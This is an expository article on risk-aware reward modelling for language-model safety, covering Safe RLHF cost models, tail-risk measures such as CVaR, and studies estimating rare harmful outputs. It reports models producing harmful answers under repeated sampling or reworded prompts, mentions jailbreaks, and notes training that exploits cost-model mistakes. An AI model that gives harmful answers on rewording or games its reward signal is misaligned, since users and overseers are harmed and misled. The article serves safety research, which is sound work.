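# Distributional and Risk-Aware Reward Modelling: Judging Harmful Outputs by the Cost Distribution Instead of the Average

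## Cost models, average cost and measures of tail risk

Distributional and risk-aware reward modelling is a family of methods for making language models less harmful. A language model answers the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and its answers vary in how harmful they are. Nearly all of them may be innocuous while a few are very bad. Developers commonly score the answers with a second model, called the cost model, and train the language model until the average score is low enough. Distributional methods also take account of how the scores vary around that average, and risk-aware methods give extra weight to the highest scores, which form the tail of the distribution. Much of the mathematics comes from finance, where banks and insurers had long needed to quantify rare, large losses.

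### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual three stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next they have the model write several answers to each prompt, ask people which ones they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers earn higher rewards. Researchers call the language model a policy because, for each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over possible responses $y$.

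The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater picks either one is 50%, and a lead of 2 points raises the leader's chance to 88%. Training lowers the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the rated pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the rater picked and $y_l$ is the other one. This loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 when the picked response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and the reward has no natural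 zero.

In the last stage the developers solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Without it, a policy can wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

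### Safe RLHF and its limit on the average

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal that mentions the legal risks, but less harmless. A rater who can give only one preference has to decide privately how much each quality counts. Dai and colleagues instead asked raters to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters then agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single combined preference.

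The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings train the cost model $C$, whose score is higher for more harmful responses, and for this the raters supply something extra. Before ranking, they check each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Write $s=+1$ for an unsafe response and $s=-1$ for a safe one, and let $y_w$ now be the more harmful response of the pair. The loss is the average of

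$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The other two terms set the zero point, which the first leaves undefined, by pushing the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly 0.

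On test data, the first-round cost model gave 95.62% of responses a score with the correct sign, but ordered only 74.47% of pairs correctly. A later version, trained on data from all three rounds, got 85.83% of signs and 70.44% of pairs right. Some of the ordering errors must come from the labels, given how often the raters disagree. Still, tail measures depend on the size of a cost score, which is less reliable than its sign.

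What Dai and colleagues wanted was a policy whose every response costs zero or less. They judged that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)]\le b.$$

The threshold $b$ was 0 in the first of their three training rounds and −3 in the other two. They describe it as a control on the probability of harmful responses. The control is indirect because cost distributions with the same average can have different probabilities of harm.

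To solve the problem they put a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on cost, the Lagrange multiplier of constrained optimisation, and look for the solution of

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-b)\big].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy with the penalty weight $\lambda$ held at its current value, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second updates $\lambda$ by the rule $\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\gamma\,\lambda_k(\mathbb{E}[C]-b)$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for $\mathbb{E}[C]$. The penalty on harm rises while the average cost is above the limit $b$ and falls once it is below, which gives helpfulness more weight again.

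Each response enters the objective through $R-\lambda C$, so lowering a cost from 8 to 7 improves the objective exactly as much as lowering one from −2 to −3. Because $\lambda$ is adjusted using only the average cost, the pressure against all harm, including rare and severe harm, weakens as soon as the average meets its limit.

The method worked well on the measures Dai and colleagues chose. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of its responses harmful, down from 53.08%. Most of the evaluation prompts were meant to elicit harmful responses, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. Human judges also rated the final model higher than the original, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost,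 between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as adjusting the weight during training.

Later work often refers back to this constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restate it almost unchanged before proposing alternatives, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the alternating updates to multimodal models.

### What a cost distribution looks like

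Much of this work draws on *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from questions that red-teamers wrote to provoke models into harmful answers. Its larger version holds 333,963 safety annotations on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and the raters marked 55.36% of them unsafe.

Ji and colleagues also plotted a cost distribution before and after safety training. They collected Alpaca-7B's responses to red-team prompts, scored each one with a fixed cost model, and plotted how many responses fell at each score. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF and repeated the process with the same cost model. The distribution moved left, towards lower cost, while the matching distribution of rewards moved right. The leftward shift means that cost scores generally fell, but it doesn't show how far the right-hand end, where the worst responses lie, moved.

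The scatter plots in Dai and colleagues' paper show how such a distribution changed over all three rounds. Alpaca-7B's responses were split almost evenly between costs above and below zero. The first round shifted them towards lower cost, the second left fewer with costs above zero, and the third raised rewards while most responses stayed harmless. For these plots, the models answered greedily, choosing the most likely next word at each step, so each model gave one response per prompt. The plots therefore show variation across prompts, but not between repeated answers to the same prompt.

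In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set. A model with only supervised fine-tuning had an average cost of 10.63, with a spread of 19.72. Beaver-v1, the product of Safe RLHF's first round, had an average of −11.64 and a spread of 10.14. The two were trained from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Safe RLHF, but it gives an idea of the scale. The averages differ by 22 points, and Beaver-v1's spread is about half as wide. One version of their own method, which pursues the constrained goal without reinforcement learning, had an average of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. This satisfies a limit of 0 on the average, but the spread is nearly thirty times the margin. Liu, Zheng and Sun note that the objective concerns expected cost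 and does little about variance.

### Three different spreads of scores

So far "distribution" has meant the output-cost distribution, the spread of cost scores over the responses a policy produces. If a model answers the same question 1,000 times and every response is scored, the 1,000 scores are its output-cost distribution for that prompt. Pooling the scores over many prompts gives the kind of distribution that Ji and colleagues plotted. Safe RLHF uses only the average of this distribution. Methods that train against tail risk use more of it. Liu and colleagues (2026) work with the distribution for each prompt separately, while *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled distributions.

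A rating distribution is the spread of scores that different people would give to one fixed response. In the larger BeaverTails set, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each question-answer pair, and they agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. Suppose three of them read the same answer to a contested political question, and two call it safe and one unsafe. That spread doesn't depend on the policy, because the text is fixed and only the reader changes. Reward models that predict a range of scores for one response may be designed to capture this kind of spread. The Safe RLHF loss uses a single safety label for each response, so disagreement can appear only as a cost closer to zero. Ji and colleagues concede that their 70 or so raters came from similar cultural backgrounds, and a more diverse group might well disagree more.

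Model uncertainty is doubt about the right score that comes from the cost model's limited data. BeaverTails has many examples of violence and incitement but, by its makers' own account, too few of child abuse and animal abuse. A cost model trained on it therefore has less evidence to use when scoring a response about cruelty to animals. Several thousand more labels of that kind would reduce this uncertainty, though more labels would not resolve people's disagreements about politics. Developers usually estimate model uncertainty by training several cost models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores for the same response differ.

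Rater disagreement, scarce training data and the frequency of harmful outputs are easy to confuse because a single cost score can hide any of them. The Safe RLHF loss treats $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that a response is labelled unsafe. A cost near 0 therefore means roughly even odds, either because raters were split or because the training data contained few similar responses. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither indicates how often the policy will produce such a response.

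Chittepu and colleagues describe HC-RLHF, a successor to Safe RLHF that accounts for uncertainty in the estimated average cost. Developers can only estimate this average from a finite sample, which may by chance make it look lower than it is. HC-RLHF still constrains the average, but requires it to stay under its limit with high confidence.

### Measures of tail risk

Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs. Model A produces 990 with a cost of −2 and 10 with a cost of +8, while every output from Model B has a cost of −1.5. If a cost above zero counts as unsafe, 1% of A's outputs are unsafe and none of B's are. The average cost is −1.9 for A and −1.5 for B, so A meets a limit of −1.8 on average cost but B does not. Whether that result is a mistake depends on how bad a cost of +8 is, but a developer would at least want to know about A's ten unsafe outputs, which can't be seen from the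 average.

The measures below describe the output-cost distribution by its quantiles. The quantile $Q_C(q)$ is the lowest cost $c$ such that at least a fraction $q$ of outputs have cost $c$ or less. Let $\alpha$ be the worst share, the fraction of worst outcomes of interest, such as 1%. Notation differs between papers. Chittepu and colleagues write 0.99 where others write 0.01.

**Value at risk** (VaR) is the cost at which the worst share begins:

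$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=Q_C(1-\alpha).$$

Of model A's 1,000 outputs, 990 cost −2 or less, so its value at risk is −2 at both the worst 1% and the worst 5%. Model B's is −1.5 at every level, which makes B look riskier. At the worst 0.9%, however, A's value at risk jumps to 8. At exactly 1%, the result depends on which end one counts from. Liu and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, define value at risk for rewards, counting up from the worst. Applying their definition to A's costs with the signs reversed gives a result that corresponds to a cost of 8. Value at risk is this fragile because it depends on a single point of the distribution. For the same reason, it would still be −2 at the worst 5% if the ten bad outputs cost 800 each.

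**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

At the worst 1%, this measure is the average cost of A's ten harmful outputs, which is 8. At the worst 5%, the average also includes forty harmless outputs, so it falls to $(10\times 8+40\times(-2))/50=0$. B stays at −1.5 in both cases. A is worse than B by this measure for any worst share under 20%. At a share of 100%, the measure equals the plain average.

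Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that finds both quantities at once. For costs the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad (z)_+=\max(z,0).$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which outputs exceed it. For A at the worst 5%, setting $\eta=-2$ means that ten outputs in a thousand exceed the threshold by 10 points each, an average excess of 0.1. Dividing by 0.05 gives 2, and adding $\eta$ gives a total of 0. With $\eta=8$ nothing exceeds the threshold and the total is 8, while with $\eta=-3$ the total is 19. The minimum is 0, at $\eta=-2$, and this threshold is also A's value at risk. At the worst 1%, every threshold from −2 to 8 gives the same total of 8, so the ambiguity in A's value at risk does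 not affect its conditional value at risk. The formula can be estimated by averaging over samples without sorting them, which suits gradient-based training. For rewards, where low is bad, the expression becomes a maximum, $\max_\eta\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(\eta-Z)_+]\}$.

Many texts define conditional value at risk as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk, $\mathbb{E}[C\mid C\ge\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha]$, but implementing that definition can give wrong results. A notebook entitled *stochastic risk measures* presents it as equivalent to the minimum, which is true for continuous distributions but not for model A. Model A's value at risk is −2 and all 1,000 of its outputs cost at least −2, so the definition returns the ordinary average, −1.9, at both the worst 1% and the worst 5%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002)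 extended the theory to discrete distributions like this one, which matter in practice because people often work from finite samples, and always do with language models.

Tail risk also depends on whether one pools outputs across prompts before taking the tail. Liu and colleagues' 2026 objective takes the worst share of responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose A's outputs are ten responses to each of 100 prompts. If all ten harmful responses answer the same prompt, that prompt scores 8, the other 99 score −2, and the average is −1.9 whatever share is used. If the ten harmful responses answer ten different prompts, the average at the worst 10% is −1.0. Pooled over prompts, the worst 1% has a cost of 8 in both cases. A per-prompt measure accounts for unlucky draws on a given prompt, but it can miss a prompt that the model always answers badly.

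**The entropic risk measure** does without a cut-off. It weights every output exponentially by its cost and then converts the result back to the original scale:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_t(C)=\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tC}\big],\qquad t>0.$$

Model A's value at $t=1$ is $\log(0.99\,e^{-2}+0.01\,e^{8})=\log(0.13+29.81)$, or about 3.4. The ten harmful outputs account for more than 99% of the sum inside the logarithm. B's value is −1.5 for every $t$, because all its outputs have the same cost. The measure approaches the average cost as $t$ shrinks towards zero and the worst cost as $t$ grows. A scores −1.83 at $t=0.1$, −0.19 at $t=0.5$ and 5.70 at $t=2$.

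The drawback is that the effect of $t$ depends on the scale of the scores, so a value tuned for one cost model may not suit another. If all of A's costs doubled, the measure at $t=1$ would rise from 3.4 to 11.4, while conditional value at risk would only double. On scores that spread over 20 points, like those Liu, Zheng and Sun reported, a few of the worst outputs would almost entirely determine the result at $t=1$.

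**Spectral risk measures** generalise conditional value at risk. They are weighted averages of the quantiles,

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 Q_C(q)\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ are never negative, add up to 1 and never fall as $q$ rises, so that a worse quantile always counts at least as much as a better one. Chittepu and colleagues list several choices of $w$. Model A makes it easy to see what they do, because its quantiles take only two values. If a measure puts weight $m$ on the worst 1%, A scores $-2+10m$.

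| Measure | Weight $w(q)$ | Weight on A's worst 1% | Value for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $1$ | 1% | −1.90 |
| Linear | $2q$ | 2% | −1.80 |
| Power, $k=9$ | $(1+k)\,q^{k}$ | 9.6% | −1.04 |
| Exponential, $k=10$ | $k\,e^{kq}/(e^{k}-1)$ | 9.5% | −1.05 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $20$ for $q\ge 0.95$, else $0$ | 20% | 0.00 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $100$ for $q\ge 0.99$, else $0$ | 100% | 8.00 |

A looks worse than B once the worst 1% carries more than 5% of the weight. Linear weighting gives the worst 1% far less than that, even though it sounds risk-averse. It puts A at −1.801 to three decimals, just below the limit of −1.8, so A would still pass. Value at risk is outside the family because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on those beyond it. The entropic measure is also outside the family.

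*Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* sets out the spectral family for finance and shows that all its members are coherent, meaning they satisfy a short list of consistency rules. One rule is that pooling two portfolios must never give a risk greater than the sum of their separate risks. The paper finds no natural candidate among the weightings that satisfy these rules and leaves the choice to the investor's subjective aversion to risk. A developer who picks a weighting for a chatbot makes the same kind of judgement about how much worse a rare severe output is than a common mild one.

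**First-order stochastic dominance** avoids choosing weights at all. One cost distribution is better than another in this sense only if it is at least as low at every quantile:

$$Q_{A}(q)\le Q_{B}(q)\quad\text{for all } q\in[0,1].$$

Equivalently, for every cost level $c$, model A has at least as large a fraction of its outputs at or below $c$ as model B does. Chittepu and colleagues, who turn dominance into a training constraint, use the textbook convention that the larger variable dominates, so in their notation the policy with higher costs dominates.

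When the condition holds, A is no worse than B on the average, on value at risk and conditional value at risk at any share, on every spectral measure and on the entropic measure at any $t$. Because the condition is so strong, it leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, including those of models A and B. A's cost is lower by 0.5 over the first 99% of quantiles and higher by 9.5 over the last 1%. For A to dominate, all ten of its harmful outputs would have to come down to −1.5 or below. Multiplying each gap by its width gives 0.495 in A's favour and 0.095 in B's, and the difference of 0.4 is the difference between the two averages. The average therefore favours A, even though B's advantage over the last 1% is nineteen times as large as A's advantage over the rest.

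## When average cost misjudges harm

Suppose a model answers a million queries a day, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Its developer should expect an average of one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%, and over a week it is more than 99.9%. Yet one harmful answer hardly changes the day's average cost. If it costs 20 and all the others cost −2, the average is −1.999978 instead of −2.

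Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same figures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, although in a footnote they treat the expected count of one as the probability of at least one. This error doesn't weaken their argument. People now query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare answers will turn up.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

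Angell and colleagues took 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. They left out jailbreaks, prompts engineered to get around safety training. Five open-weight models answered each query once greedily and then 10,000 times by sampling from their own word probabilities. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

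| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to make a fake passport. In another sample, it warned that this was illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes".

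The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more queries after 1,000 samples per query. Their greedy decoding results, however, were 1.6% for both models, so by those figures the models went from a tie to a gap of ten percentage points.

The right-hand column counts every query that produced at least one bad answer in 10,000. A query with a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer therefore has a 63% chance of being included, even though someone who asked it once would almost certainly get a harmless reply. Similarly, if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would put 63% of queries in the column. Olmo-3-7B's result of 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, because an error rate much above 1 in 50,000 would have produced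 a higher figure. The same is true for the other models only if the judge errs about equally often on their answers.

### Estimating rare probabilities

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Importance sampling, an established statistical technique, needs fewer. The researcher samples from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge considers response $y$ to prompt $x$ harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the unsafe version. Then

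$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[h(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)\right].$$

In practice one averages the bracketed quantity on the right over a finite number of samples from $q$.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 1 in 10. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain the answer, each with a weight of 0.001. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, a researcher would see no harm 95% of the time.

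The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. A single estimate may still be far off if the two models differ in the kinds of harm they produce. When the unsafe version rarely writes something that the original does write, most estimates are too low and a few are much too high.

With 1,000 weighted samples per query, Angell and colleagues got estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They estimated that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, which is not the same as needing 10 to 20 times less computation. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested on 20 innocuous but leading questions. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

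However, the ordinary samples are a noisy reference. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated probability of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The samples provide almost no check on probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn questions to models that don't reason before answering.

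Estimates that need less computation made it practical to test how much the wording of a query matters. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 queries 25 times. One original query asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million. For a request for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, and a chance of 1 in 8 million is too small to verify directly, but ordinary sampling also shows that wording matters. With 100 samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries in a 100-query subset, and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

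A developer also needs to estimate the risk from untested queries. Let $F(\tau)$ be the fraction of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$. For $n$ new queries drawn independently from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. If 99.9% of queries are at or below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries, and the resulting forecasts closely matched the other 70% at several thresholds. They describe splitting the rewordings at random, which would give nearly every held-out query a close paraphrase in the first group and make the test easier than forecasting for the public's future queries.

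These estimates hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead vary the prompts and have the models answer greedily. They point out that automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that cause severe failures, can't establish how likely those failures are because the search changes which prompts get tested. Their method keeps the most severe fraction of a sample, generates more prompts at least that severe, and repeats this while tracking the probabilities. If each of four rounds keeps one tenth, the final group has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

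Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate and tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they measured overly long and repetitive answers, and drew their prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn that the results do not estimate how often such answers occur in deployment.

### The case for the average

The large number of answers a model gives is also an argument for using the average. If cost scores were proportional to harm and the harms from different answers added up, the total harm from a million answers would be a million times the average. A developer who wanted to do the least harm should then minimise the average. Using a tail measure such as conditional value at risk at the worst 1% would lead that developer to choose model B from the previous section, even though model A would do less harm in total.

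The comparison with finance also seems to support using the average. A rare loss can ruin an investor who holds one portfolio and gets one outcome, whereas a chatbot produces millions of outcomes a day, and if they are independent, unusually high and low costs largely cancel out.

One problem with this argument is that costs can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset the cost of a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is unsafe. But a very safe answer to one user does nothing for the person harmed by another answer. Model A benefits in the same way, because its 990 safe outputs contribute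 −1,980 to the total, while the harmful ones add only 80.

Peng and colleagues also showed the effect in training. They chose prompts for which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF therefore applied little pressure to reduce harm further. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe. With a version that ignored negative costs, only a few were unsafe. The comparison covered five training runs with different random seeds.

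Even without the negative scores, the positive ones would not measure the amount of harm. In the ranking part of the Safe RLHF loss, the gap between two costs represents how consistently raters consider one response worse. If they all agree that one mildly rude answer is slightly worse than another, training keeps widening the gap even though the difference is trivial. The safety labels have a similar effect. A cost of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% predicted chance of an unsafe label and a cost of 8 to 99.97%, so the higher score may reflect greater certainty with no greater harm. Conditional value at risk has the same weakness because it averages these scores.

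*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes a further criticism of pairwise cost models: the ranking term can push a safe answer above zero. Its example fixes the cost of a very safe answer at −0.9. A second answer is also safe, but raters always judge it the more harmful of the two. With $N$ such comparisons and $K$ safety labels, the second answer's best cost $C_2$ satisfies

$$\sigma(C_2)=\frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_2+0.9}}.$$

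At about two comparisons per label, the solution is $C_2=0.1$, on the unsafe side. But this result depends on holding the first answer's cost at −0.9. In actual training that cost could fall, which would satisfy the ranking while leaving both answers below zero. A second numerical example in the paper is even less convincing because it puts the safe response where the more harmful one should go in the Safe RLHF loss. Swapping them lowers the loss from the reported 12.2 to about 0.44.

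*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also claims that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words regardless of context. Asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, one model replied that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. The paper reports that, on 1,000 test answers, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

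Those figures imply an accuracy of 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with other results. Dai and colleagues reported 85.83% for the later version of their cost model, and Peng and colleagues got 85.99% from one they trained on Safe RLHF data. The discrepancy may come from a different threshold or version of the model. The locksmith example illustrates a real kind of error, but the test doesn't show how common it is.

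Even with a perfect scale of harm, addition can be the wrong way to combine harms, because some are irreversible. A company can correct bad advice about a recipe, but it can't undo a death that bad advice led to, and no number of slightly better recipes makes up for that death. Even if the death gets a very large score, averaging still implies that enough better recipes would offset it.

Harms may also be correlated, since every user gets answers from the same model. If a jailbreak spreads online once every 1,000 days and produces 1,000 harmful answers that day, the long-run average is the same as for one harmful answer a day, but 1,000 at once may overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. Harm can also fall unfairly on one group. A 1% rate of harmful answers is worse if they all go to speakers of one dialect than if they are spread across all users.

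These last two problems aren't automatically reasons to prefer tail measures. The conditional value at risk of individual answers is the same whether harmful answers arrive one at a time or all at once, and no matter who receives them. One would have to look at the distribution of total harm per day to detect bursts, and compare groups of users to detect unfairness.

### Clipping costs and limiting unsafe outputs

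A developer who accepts the objection to negative scores could stop counting them by replacing each cost $C$ with $C_+=\max(C,0)$ before averaging. Model A then scores $(10\times 8)/1000=0.08$ and model B scores 0. The developer could instead limit the probability of an unsafe output, which is 1% for A and 0 for B. Both methods favour B, and neither requires a model that predicts a distribution.

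Counting unsafe outputs uses only the sign of each cost, which cost models predict more accurately than they order pairs, but it ignores severity. If A's ten harmful outputs each had a cost of 800, the unsafe share would still be 1%, while the clipped average would rise to 8.

The count also treats a cost of −1.5 as certainly safe, whereas under the Safe RLHF loss it corresponds to an 18% chance of an unsafe label. Averaging these predicted chances over all outputs gives 12.8% for A and 18.2% for B, which reverses the ranking. The reliability of a limit on the probability of harm therefore depends on whether scores near zero translate into accurate probabilities.

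The clipped average is closely related to conditional value at risk. Setting the trial threshold $\eta$ to zero in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives an upper bound,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[C_+].$$

For A at the worst 1%, the bound is $0.08/0.01=8$, which equals the true value. At the worst 5%, the bound is 1.6 and the true value is 0. Keeping the clipped average low therefore keeps conditional value at risk low too. The main difference is that the threshold for conditional value at risk comes from the distribution, so the measure can still distinguish between models whose costs are all below zero, while the clipped average is 0 for all of them.

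Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) trains with costs clipped at zero, which is what "rectified" means here. It aims for every answer to have a cost of zero or less, which is equivalent to requiring $\mathbb{E}[C_+]=0$. During training, safe answers count only towards helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty with weight $\lambda$. This weight grows by an amount proportional to the average clipped cost, up to a fixed cap. It never falls, so the penalty doesn't ease once the ordinary average looks good.

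They tested the method on two base models. SACPO, one of the comparison methods, pursues a limit on average cost without reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Training | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
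| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO also slightly raised the average helpfulness reward of both base models, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. The average cost and the share of costs at or below zero come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so these measures favour methods that exploit its mistakes. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, also ranked RePO first, though on a largely different set of prompts.

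Clipping's share of the gain is less certain. Other differences may have affected the comparison with Safe RLHF, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of clipping alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, and for Llama-3.2-3B, they used different learning rates for the two methods. RePO also had the lowest average cost on both base models, so the results don't establish that it produces fewer high-cost outputs than another method with the same average would.

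CS-RLHF, the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, clips at a different point. Its training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\big),$$

where $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$ stays fixed. Averaging comes before clipping, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. Its cost model leaves them less room to do so. It learns from safe and unsafe labels alone, using 2,500 prompt-response pairs, and outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so no answer can earn a large negative score. If those probabilities are accurate, the average is the overall probability of an unsafe output, and CS-RLHF amounts to a limit on that probability.

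The "certifiable" in the name refers to a theorem. If $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the policy that maximises the objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that no policy within the limit has a negative average reward. Without this assumption, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large. The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, and it holds only if training finds the policy that maximises the objective.

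*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested its new cost model and clipped objective separately and together, replacing those of Safe RLHF. Human evaluators judged 64.0% of answers safe with both original parts, 70.3% with only the new objective, 75.3% with only the new cost model, and 93.6% with both new parts. Changing both also raised the share of answers that were both safe and helpful from 59.2% to 90.3%. These results suggest that the cost model matters more than the clipped objective, but that the two work much better together. The test prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data, which may have favoured that model.

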